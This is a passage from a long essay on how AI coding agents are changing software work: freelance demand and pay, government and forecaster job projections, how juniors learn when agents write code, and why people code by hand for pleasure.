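*Who Is AI Replacing?* found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that needed manual skills. More freelancers then competed for each remaining job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes another study, in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less. Experienced freelancers suffered more than others, although among employees, experienced workers have done better than beginners.

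One explanation is that a company values an experienced employee's knowledge of its own software, which a freelancer on a short contract doesn't have. An experienced freelancer mainly offers better work than a cheaper rival, and AI can narrow that difference.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested this idea on 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each of 49,610 freelancers would win, then measured how much the prediction relied on price and how much on skills, education, experience and reputation. After ChatGPT's release, the importance of these signs of ability fell by about 7.8 per cent in the work most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure, and the importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Clients also shifted towards cheaper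 freelancers, and both changes were still growing at the end of the period.

One would expect this if clients increasingly saw freelancers' work as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that rates for coding have fallen. The study covers all kinds of freelance work, from design to accounting, and has each person's advertised rate only from March 2026. It also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by then, who may have been hit hardest.

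Some clients have started to pay for skill in using AI coding tools. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported an Upwork analysis that found growing demand for people with this skill, including generalists who use the tools to both code and design. Upwork has an interest in good news about freelancing, but the finding is consistent with the example of the eight-hour task, in which a person is still paid for an hour of work on the agent's code.

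### Why pay may change later than hiring

A company can stop advertising junior jobs in a week, but cutting existing staff's salaries is much harder because it damages morale and the best people may leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this wage stickiness as one possible reason pay has hardly changed. They also suggest that AI may be raising the value of some people's expertise and lowering the value of others', so the effects cancel out.

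Employers can still reduce pay slowly. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and a company freezes salaries for three years, its developers lose about 8.5 per cent of their buying power without seeing a smaller payslip. Technology companies can also offer less stock or smaller bonuses. The payroll study's measure of base pay excludes both, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that such extras are largest in many of the occupations most exposed to AI.

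Weak hiring may eventually hold down the pay of employed developers too. A developer's best argument for a raise is an offer from another company, and such offers become rarer when companies compete less for staff. Experienced developers have largely avoided this so far because employers still want them to direct and check agents. If companies keep hiring few beginners and agents still need supervision, experienced developers could even become scarcer and better paid in ten years.

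## Forecasts of software jobs

Whether experienced developers become scarce depends partly on the demand for developers in ten years. The US government projects modest growth, while some people who follow AI closely think it will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. They largely agree about the state of the software industry today and disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

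### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes new ten-year projections every year, and it has lowered its forecast for developer jobs. It projected that they would grow by 17.9 per cent in 2023–33. In its newest table, published in August 2026, the projected growth is 10.2 per cent.

| Projection period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
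| 2024–34 | +15.8% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | +10.2% | −7.3% |

The latest cut is also large in absolute terms. The 2024–34 round projected that developers' jobs would rise to 1,961,400 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The new round projects 1,892,600 in 2035, about 69,000 fewer despite the extra year. BLS raised its projection for total job growth from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent at the same time, so a gloomier view of the whole economy can't explain the cut.

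The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects developers' jobs to grow almost three times as fast as jobs in general, because of demand for AI products, robotics, internet-connected devices and security software. It expects computer programmers' jobs to fall from 110,800 to 102,700. In explaining the growth in developers' jobs, the agency presents AI mostly as something they build, whereas it has treated AI mostly as something that does programmers' work.

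Even a shrinking occupation has vacancies. WageDex lists 4,400 openings a year for programmers and 95,300 for developers. But about 82 per cent of the developers' openings come from people changing occupation or leaving the labour force, and employers may not want beginners for those jobs.

### How BLS arrives at its figures

BLS starts its projections with the labour force and the whole economy, uses those to project output and jobs in each industry, and then projects jobs in each occupation (BLS, 2026, *Monthly Labor Review*).

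Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs and developers hold 4 per cent of them. If the industry grows to 105,000 jobs and the developers' share rises to 4.2 per cent, their jobs go from 4,000 to 4,410, an increase of about 10 per cent. AI might help the industry grow, or it might let the industry manage with a smaller share of developers.

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in the final year, so the projected number of jobs roughly follows the number of people who want to work. The projections therefore cannot forecast mass unemployment, because they treat developers who lose their jobs to AI as working in other occupations.

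BLS also assumes that technology and productivity will improve at about their historical pace. It considered faster progress from AI. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the economy would produce more with the same number of workers, and under full employment the job projections would not change. Uneven gains would change them, but BLS has no data on which industries would gain most. It therefore leaves out a general AI speed-up and adjusts the projections for new technology only where the evidence is convincing.

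That policy is reasonable for a statistical agency, since earlier technologies mostly changed occupations gradually, but it makes the 10.2 per cent figure less useful to a student choosing a career. BLS describes its projections as a scenario rather than a forecast, and warns that if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It also advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of changes than to exact values. So I would trust the 10.2 per cent figure less than the projection that developers will do better than programmers.

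### The new AI exposure categories

Alongside the new projections, BLS sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. The categories combine five existing measures, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three are theoretical and estimate how well AI's abilities match an occupation's work. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

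The five measures use different scales, so BLS converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 and usage ranks of 0.80 and 0.90 would have a median of 0.85 for each. An algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians.

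The categories don't predict employment, pay, productivity, how likely employers are to adopt AI, or how many workers it will replace. They also don't distinguish AI that does a task from AI that helps a person do it. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter, rank as very high. These occupations include customer service representatives, whose jobs BLS expects to fall by 5 per cent, and web developers, whose jobs it expects to grow by nearly 4 per cent.

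A more important limitation for programmers is that the categories are relative, so the ranking might stay the same even if AI became twice as good at everything. The theoretical measures are also based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023, before coding agents were very useful.

### Economists and forecasters disagree

BLS has no method for estimating how employers will respond to faster progress, so the alternative is to ask people what they expect. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, surveyed 120 economists and labour market experts, though only 70 to 100 answered several of the AI questions. Respondents named the occupations where they expected AI to cause the largest job losses and the largest job gains over the next year, and software development came near the top of both lists.

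According to CIO Dive, roughly one in five economists on the panel thought software development was the occupation most likely to lose jobs, while 13 expected AI to add jobs there. No economist put the same occupation on both lists, so these answers reflect disagreement between economists. Those who expected losses in software development tended to expect gains in data analysis and IT infrastructure. On a separate question about overall employment, the panel expected software development and administrative assistance to shrink most.

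Seventy per cent of the economists expected AI to bring a modest to moderate rise in productivity over the next three years, and only 4 per cent expected a transformative one. They answered before the more capable models of that autumn came out.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect total US employment to fall by around 3 per cent by 2035, according to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, whereas BLS projects a rise of around 3 per cent. Much of that difference comes from BLS's assumption of full employment, which the forecasters don't have to make. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 per cent, and developers to be among those with the largest falls.

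If developers' jobs fell by 17.2 per cent, about 1.42 million would remain in 2035, 470,000 fewer than BLS projects. On Metaculus' *Software Developers* page, the forecaster Nathan Metzger puts the occupation first "on the chopping block" because it has almost no chance of legal protection. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* lists developers' high pay as a reason for employers to cut their jobs. It also lists the argument from elastic demand, that cheaper software leads to more projects.

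### When could AI do the whole job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that people will still do much of the economy's work in 2035, which most of these forecasters assume (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

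AI has progressed fastest on well-defined problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

Patel thinks much of AI research is like this, because a company can try a new training method and measure whether the model improves. AI could therefore take over AI research even if it remained poor at asking deep questions. The faster research would then soon produce systems that are good at everything else.

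Coding resembles mathematics in that an agent can test its program, but it can't learn from a test what a shop's owner wants to charge for delivery. Patel's comparison with mathematics is therefore a strong reason to expect rapid progress in writing code, but the argument for rapid progress in the rest of a developer's job depends on AI research accelerating.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. But Google found no significant acceleration of its research in October.

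Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree about whether better AI alone can keep research accelerating when the supply of computer chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this acceleration will more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after.

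Kokotajlo's group also forecasts a milestone closer to programmers' work, the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A company could pass that point and still employ engineers, just as a farmer who would rather lose every hired hand than the tractor would still prefer to keep both. The definition also concerns companies with the best AI and the staff most used to it, not a hospital or an insurer with software from the 1990s.

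The date depends heavily on judgement as well. The forecast extrapolates METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete by the time it would take a person. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that decision alone brings the date forward by

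4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 months

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would be. They now also extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which moved their forecast dates slightly earlier.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and people to have to adapt a lot. As an example of how slowly jobs can disappear, Metaculus forecaster Patrick Molgaard notes that photographic process workers' jobs took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, although their work was effectively obsolete. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer who is 30 today would be only 35 after a similar decline.

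### How earlier predictions turned out

In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected programmers' jobs to fall from 121,200 to 113,900. Its newer table shows 110,800 in 2025, already below the 2034 projection, so BLS was right to expect a decline but badly underestimated its speed. Some of the drop may have happened earlier, because the surveys behind BLS's estimates span three years, and employers may have reclassified some programmers as "developers" in their records.

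Developer jobs grew by 1.4 per cent from 2024 to 2025, close to the 1.5 per cent a year that the projection implied. One year is too short to tell much about the decade, especially as most of the improvement in coding agents came after 2025.

BLS projects large totals more accurately than small occupations such as computer programmers. In its 2016–26 round, it projected 167.6 million American jobs in 2026. The total had already reached 170.3 million in 2025, less than 2 per cent above the projection.

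Predictions from AI companies have often been too early. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores this as a miss. AI was writing about half of Google's code in autumn 2025. At Anthropic, however, it was writing more than 90 per cent by November 2026, so Amodei's prediction was perhaps a year early for the most enthusiastic companies.

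Amodei's 90 per cent prediction was also about code rather than jobs. American developers' employment did not collapse as AI's share of new code rose, so reading the figure as a forecast of layoffs would have been much further off than his prediction was.

Of the five predictions settled in the ledger by September 2026, four were wrong, all by expecting too much of AI too soon. They include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest predictions, which are the most likely to be exaggerated. More careful forecasters have recently expected too little. Kokotajlo and his colleagues found in April that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Patel changed his mind in the same direction in November. The failed predictions are therefore a good reason to doubt that jobs will vanish by a certain date,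 but they give little reason to expect AI's abilities to level off.

### What the forecasts mean for paid hand coding

In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Seldo (2026) explicitly states two assumptions behind a ten-year forecast. The first is that agents will take over all of software development, including testing, fixing and running programs. The second is that demand for software has no upper limit. Together they imply plenty of jobs for "product engineers", who work out what people want. Seldo writes that readers who reject the second assumption will probably think the profession is doomed.

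Either way, the first assumption is enough to end paid hand coding. BLS's assumption of gradual progress is the most favorable to it, because employers would keep paying people to write the code that agents get wrong. Even then, the number of developers matters less than how much each codes by hand.

The table assumes that a developer codes by hand for 12 hours a week in 2025. It shows how much the total amount of paid hand coding would change by 2035 if those weekly hours fell to six or to one. The job numbers come from BLS's projection and from the 17.2 per cent fall that Metaculus forecasters expect for highly exposed occupations.

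| Change in developers' jobs | Six hours a week each | One hour a week each |
|---|---|---|
| +10.2% | −45% | −91% |
| −17.2% | −59% | −93% |

With one hour a week, a difference of 470,000 jobs hardly affects the result. Erdil's later date makes little difference either. Full automation covers every kind of work, including physical tasks that robots are still learning, so someone who expects it in 2040 can still expect agents to write nearly all commercial code many years earlier.

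## How people learn to code well when AI writes the code

If developers cut their hand coding from twelve hours a week to one, employers stop paying for most of the practice that made earlier programmers good at it. Programmers have usually studied first, at university or alone, until they knew a language and could break a problem into parts. Then a company paid them for several years to do small tasks on a real program while experienced colleagues reviewed their code.

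Suppose a customer of the online shop complains about paying for delivery on a $50 order. A junior developer has to find the right function among thousands of files, work out the error, change `>` to `>=` and check that nothing else relied on the old rule. In review, a senior colleague asks whether the shop counts the $50 before or after a discount. The fix adds one character, but the junior developer now knows how the shop calculates its prices and will be more careful with boundary conditions. *Agents That Teach* (2026) calls this incidental learning, because the developer set out to fix a problem and learned from searching, comparing solutions and writing one by hand.

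Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, connect junior work to two theories of learning. Lave and Wenger, who studied apprenticeship, argued that newcomers become competent by starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm and gradually taking on more important ones. Kapur's theory of "productive failure" is that people understand an unfamiliar problem better if they struggle with it before someone explains it. On this view, the time a junior spends lost in a company's code is useful training.

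### What happens when an agent fixes the small bugs

A senior developer can now give a customer's complaint to an agent and have a fix in minutes. Explaining the job to a junior, waiting for the result and reviewing it would take longer. Yu and Moon call it absorption when seniors use AI to do work that used to go to juniors. The senior's choice is sensible each time, but the junior misses a chance to make mistakes and have someone correct them. The junior is then less ready for harder tasks, which gives the senior another reason to use the agent.

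Yu and Moon argue that students can't easily solve the problem alone, because AI use has become normal in university classes. They also argue that seniors and juniors see the situation too differently to correct it together. They based their account on interviews in March 2026 with 14 people in South Korea, whom they recruited through their own networks. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not started work. The interviews therefore offer some evidence of how the process works, but not of how common it is.

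### Why companies leave the training to their rivals

*The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, starts from an older problem Gary Becker identified. Companies have little reason to pay for training in skills that are equally useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person afterwards.

Suppose a company spends $50,000 worth of its senior developers' time teaching a junior, whose market salary then rises by $40,000. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer the higher salary immediately. The first company has to match it or lose the developer, and either way it doesn't get its $50,000 back. Every company wants experienced developers to hire in ten years but would rather have another company train them.

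Employers used to get around this by having juniors do useful work for less than it was worth. Garicano's example is a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews, which covers the lawyer's salary and training. If AI does the routine work, the firm has to pay for the training and hope that the trainee stays.

*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models this mathematically. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the model assumes that apprentices can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for it. AI raises the amount a junior must know to be more useful than AI alone. It may also let a fully trained person produce more.

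Training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a trained person's output is more than e (about 2.718) times that of a novice who can only just outperform AI.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Let H be the yearly value of a trained developer's output and r the yearly rate at which people discount future money. The junior earns nothing during training and keeps all of H afterwards. With t years to go, that prospect is worth the same as earning H × e^(−rt) a year from now on. A junior who could already earn more than this would leave, so the employer has to teach slowly enough to keep the junior's output at or below it. The growth in the junior's output then exactly offsets the discounting, and training that lasts T years is worth

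T × H × e^(−rT)

to the employer. This is largest when T = 1/r, and the junior then starts at H/e, or 37 per cent of a trained developer's output. A floor lower than that makes no difference. If the floor is higher, the junior has to start at the floor, which leaves less to learn and makes the training shorter. With r at 20 per cent:

| Trained developer's yearly output | Floor set by AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the employer |
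|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| $200,000 | $150,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 years | $216,000 |
| $450,000 | $150,000 | 3 | 5 years | $828,000 |

The amount in the last column has to cover the cost of teaching and any salary. If these come to $250,000, the employer would train nobody in the third case. But training doesn't end as soon as the ratio falls below e, because at a ratio of 2 the employer loses only about 6 per cent of the value.

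For programmers, both the ceiling and the floor are rising. At a company studied by He and colleagues, the heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, which suggests a higher ceiling. Agents that finish a day's coding raise the floor. If agents also become good at design and checking, the ratio of ceiling to floor will fall towards 1, and *Training in the Age of AI* warns that further advances could then bring "wholesale career collapse".

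Garicano and Rayo's possible remedies all have drawbacks. Juniors could agree to work for less after their training, but something would have to bind them to stay. Governments could pay, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90 per cent of wage costs for certain training. Universities could teach enough for graduates to start above the floor, but they would have to teach more as it rises.

### Shen and Tamkin's experiment

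Even juniors who find a job may learn less if AI does the difficult parts. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 developers who used Python at least once a week. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

The developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin had to record participants' screens because about 35 per cent of the no-AI group in an early pilot had used AI anyway.

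The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors with Trio and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. Finding errors is the skill a developer most needs for checking an agent's work.

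How people used AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
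| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people in the first three rows did about as well as those who worked without AI. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a year later. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less thought from the user.

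### When AI helps people learn

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar loss among beginners. They gave 55 computer science students in Sydney three short tasks in the language C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the tasks, and the search group scored 69 per cent. Two days later, the students answered questions about the work, and the ChatGPT group scored 39 per cent to the search group's 52 per cent. Some questions concerned details of the students' own solutions, which people remember better if they wrote the code themselves. The ChatGPT group credited themselves with 45 per cent of their code, compared with 81 per cent in the search group.

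An experiment outside programming had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays, but their essays were no better when they wrote without AI a week later.

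Differences in the tasks and instructions may explain the two results. A good explanation can teach a student what gene editing is, but programmers learn to find errors mainly through practice. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to hand the work to AI. In both experiments, people who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for finished work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which using AI made people do worse when they later worked without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

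Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain in rating. People who had qualified for major contests that ban AI showed no significant link. They may use AI to practise rather than to avoid practising, though the signs could also reflect a choice of easier problems.

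### Do experienced programmers lose their skill?

Many developers fear forgetting how to program, which is different from failing to learn a new library. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2 per cent of surveyed practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge of using AI, but notes that these answers don't establish any measurable change in ability. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) asks how an engineer can manage work that he is forgetting how to do himself.

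Developers seem to practise less. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that engineers working with AI say they break down problems, use debugging tools and read documentation less often. Some of this practice may no longer be necessary, just as few programmers now need to practise writing machine code.

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, experienced doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this evidence contested because the study was observational, and for software it finds only industry usage data and developers' own reports. It also cites research on airline pilots, whose manual skills largely survived automation but who got worse at diagnosing failures. If programmers are similar,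 they may keep their command of a programming language but get worse at working out why an agent's code fails.

The programmer Addy Osmani thinks developers now have to practise on purpose. In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), he suggests that newcomers guess at an answer before asking an agent, predict what might fail, and occasionally solve a problem by hand. At work, this practice competes with pressure to produce more.

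### Computer science students and graduates

Students have noticed the fall in junior hiring. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 per cent. Philosophy and art history graduates had higher employment rates. By spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information science at four-year institutions had fallen by 8.4 per cent.

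Graduates are struggling partly because of AI and partly because many more people are competing for junior jobs. The number of recent graduates in these subjects tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. Fewer students now will mean less competition in a few years, but also fewer people who could become senior developers.

Jack Zemke sent out hundreds of job applications before graduating from Tulane University, and most went unanswered. At a conference, he then met an employee of a civil engineering firm who wanted an "evangelist" for AI. He worked at the firm for a year before moving to an AI start-up. Collins Kibet, a graduate from Kenya who needs an employer to sponsor his visa, also sent out hundreds of applications. He got a handful of interviews, mostly with AI bots, and started his own software company.

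Universities say that most graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. But a graduate who is the only programmer at an engineering firm has no senior colleague to review their code. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches at Tulane, said companies want graduates who can skip the junior role and start in something like middle management. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, warned that unless hiring changes, companies are "not going to have mid-level career people in a few years".

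### Learning to code well without a wage

A beginner can learn to knit or write a simple program in an afternoon, but becoming very good at either takes years. Today's knitters practice unpaid, while programmers did much of their practice at work. Someone who codes by hand at work for 12 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, gets 2,880 hours of practice in five years. A hobbyist coding three hours a week would need more than 18 years to match that, and would usually have no experienced colleague checking the code.

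Still, many programmers began as children, with nobody paying them, and the tools are free. The International Olympiad in Informatics, one of the contests Yao studied, is for school pupils, some of whom solve problems that most professionals couldn't. Contest problems are short, though, and don't teach anyone to maintain a program that fifty people have been changing for ten years. A hobbyist who wants that experience can join an open-source project and have other volunteers review their code. Yao cites a study of six years of such projects in which developers learned most from their peers.

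AI may also replace some of the teaching. It can explain the same error as many times as a student needs, and Claude and ChatGPT both have modes designed for learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a learning environment in which students write and run code with an AI's guidance. They improved more than students with an ordinary chatbot, whether they started out strong or weak, but the study had only 54 participants. In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026), step-by-step AI illustrations of how a program runs helped beginners in Delft but had no significant effect in Toronto.

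Hobbyists also have less reason to let AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin's participants were in a hurry, as most employees are, while someone who codes for pleasure can spend an evening on one bug. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that many students want to try some computing even as fewer choose it as their main subject. Someone who codes for three hours a week could get good at writing small programs within a few years. Expertise in large programs will probably become rare if employers stop paying people to acquire it.

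## Why people code for pleasure

If employers stop paying for hand coding, it will last only if enough people enjoy doing it unpaid. Many programmers already code in their free time, but some do it partly to get better at their jobs, and others mostly want the finished program, which an AI agent can now produce sooner.

### How many programmers code for fun

In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, 68 per cent of those who answered the question said they coded outside work as a hobby, and 12 per cent said they didn't code outside work. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers for *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* and found that 52 per cent coded for fun even after coding all day. In the 2022 edition, *Lifestyle and Fun*, 54 per cent listed programming as a free-time hobby, just ahead of video games and television. JetBrains worded the two questions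 differently, so the figures don't show a decline.

All of these percentages are probably too high for developers in general, because respondents choose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. People who code in their free time have more reason to visit a programming website than people who code only for work. JetBrains weights its answers by country, employment and programming language, but its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) notes that users of its products may have been more likely to respond. About 17 per cent of Stack Overflow's respondents skipped the hobby question. If none of them codes for fun, the share of respondents who do falls from 68 to 57 per cent.

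Even if only one in ten of America's 1.7 million software developers codes for fun, that is about 170,000 people, more than the country employs as computer programmers.

In JetBrains' *Developers' Lifestyles*, 49 per cent of respondents said they had become developers because programming was their hobby. They were coding before anyone paid them for it, so pay can't have been its only attraction.

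However, the surveys don't show how many people code by hand for fun, because someone who has an agent write a game in their spare time could reasonably answer yes to either company's question. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 31 per cent of respondents said they had learned to use AI tools out of personal curiosity or for hobbies. The 2024 and 2025 surveys also predate the more capable agents of late 2025, so they describe the hobby at a time when people still normally wrote the code themselves.

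### What they enjoy about it

Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, expects AI to write most of the code he ships from now on. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he says some of his best memories of building software are of being "locked in", balancing several ideas while typing them out, then running the program and seeing it work. It took him years to become good enough for this, starting with a university C class he found daunting. He wonders whether he will get the same satisfaction now, since much of it came from the difficulty of writing complicated code.

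Others emphasise the pleasure of solving a puzzle. Nolan Lawson, in *We mourn our craft*, expects to miss the sleepless pursuit of an odd bug that he finally solves at two in the morning. In the online shop example, a programmer might spend an hour wondering why only a few customers complain about the delivery fee before noticing that they all spent exactly $50 and tracing the problem to a single character in the code. An agent that fixes the bug in two minutes saves the programmer that hour but also removes the moment of discovery.

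An essay on a Stanford computer science website, *Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* (2026), gives two more reasons. People who write every character of a program have the whole thing in their heads, so they know how and why it works. The program is also theirs, in the way a cup of coffee belongs to someone who chose the beans, the grind and the amount of water. The essay describes Claude Code as fast and amazing but says "there's nothing left at the end".

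A hobbyist who writes a 500-line program can understand every part of it. Most professionals work mostly on code that other people began, and nobody can keep all of a 200,000-line program in mind. In this respect, an amateur may get more from coding by hand than most professionals did.

Anil Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, says precision is part of the pleasure. He describes coding as "a little box that you can type in where things are fair", meaning that if you do exactly the right thing, it works. He thinks this is why so many coders also bake, knit or do woodworking.

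Some of the pleasure comes from other people. One reader replied to Lawson recalling two small contributions to Pinafore, a social media program Lawson used to maintain. Lawson took the time to review and correct the first one, and credited the reader in the release notes. The reader might soon be able to have AI build a personal version of Pinafore, but would not have met Lawson that way.

### People who love the craft and people who want the result

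Programmers disagree about how much they will miss writing code by hand. Les Orchard, quoted in Willison (2026), divides them into "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people". Before AI, the two groups were hard to tell apart because both wrote code by hand with the same tools. Now programmers can either direct an agent or insist on writing the code themselves, and their choice shows what motivated them.

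Dash divides coders differently, into a larger, quieter group that took up coding as a stable, well-paid career and a smaller, more visible group that sees it as a calling. People in the second group, including Dash, usually began as children and have kept coding on nights and weekends, even when it is no longer part of their jobs. He expects AI to threaten the first group's livelihoods. Members of the second may keep their jobs but find the work unrecognisable.

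He believes the second group is smaller, which seems to conflict with surveys in which most developers say they code for fun. Self-selection could explain the difference, since people with a calling are the most likely to fill in a long questionnaire about programming.

The two divisions also overlap less than one might expect. Somebody can feel called to make software, spend every evening on it, and still care mainly about the result. Steinberger, for example, starts projects for fun and leaves most of the code unread. Any survey would count such people as hobby coders, but they have little reason to write code by hand once an agent does it well. Fewer people might therefore keep coding by hand than now code for fun, perhaps far fewer.

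Some people care about more than the result, but they value making the decisions rather than writing the code. Obie Fernandez, quoted in Willison (2025), says agents will seem irrelevant to anyone who most enjoys physically writing code. For people like him, who care about judgment and trade-offs, he says agents remove the mechanical part of the work. He says typing code himself now feels like a waste of his time.

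Whether writing code feels mechanical is a matter of taste. Ben Nadel, in *Programming As A Hobby In The Age Of AI*, says none of it feels like "grunt work" to him, because every line is a choice. He enjoys trying something too clever, regretting it for three days and then replacing it with something more obvious. One of his readers, who has also coded for decades, disagreed. He had built the same basic components for project after project, and using AI agents made him realize how much of that was grunt work.

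### Programmers who enjoy it more with AI

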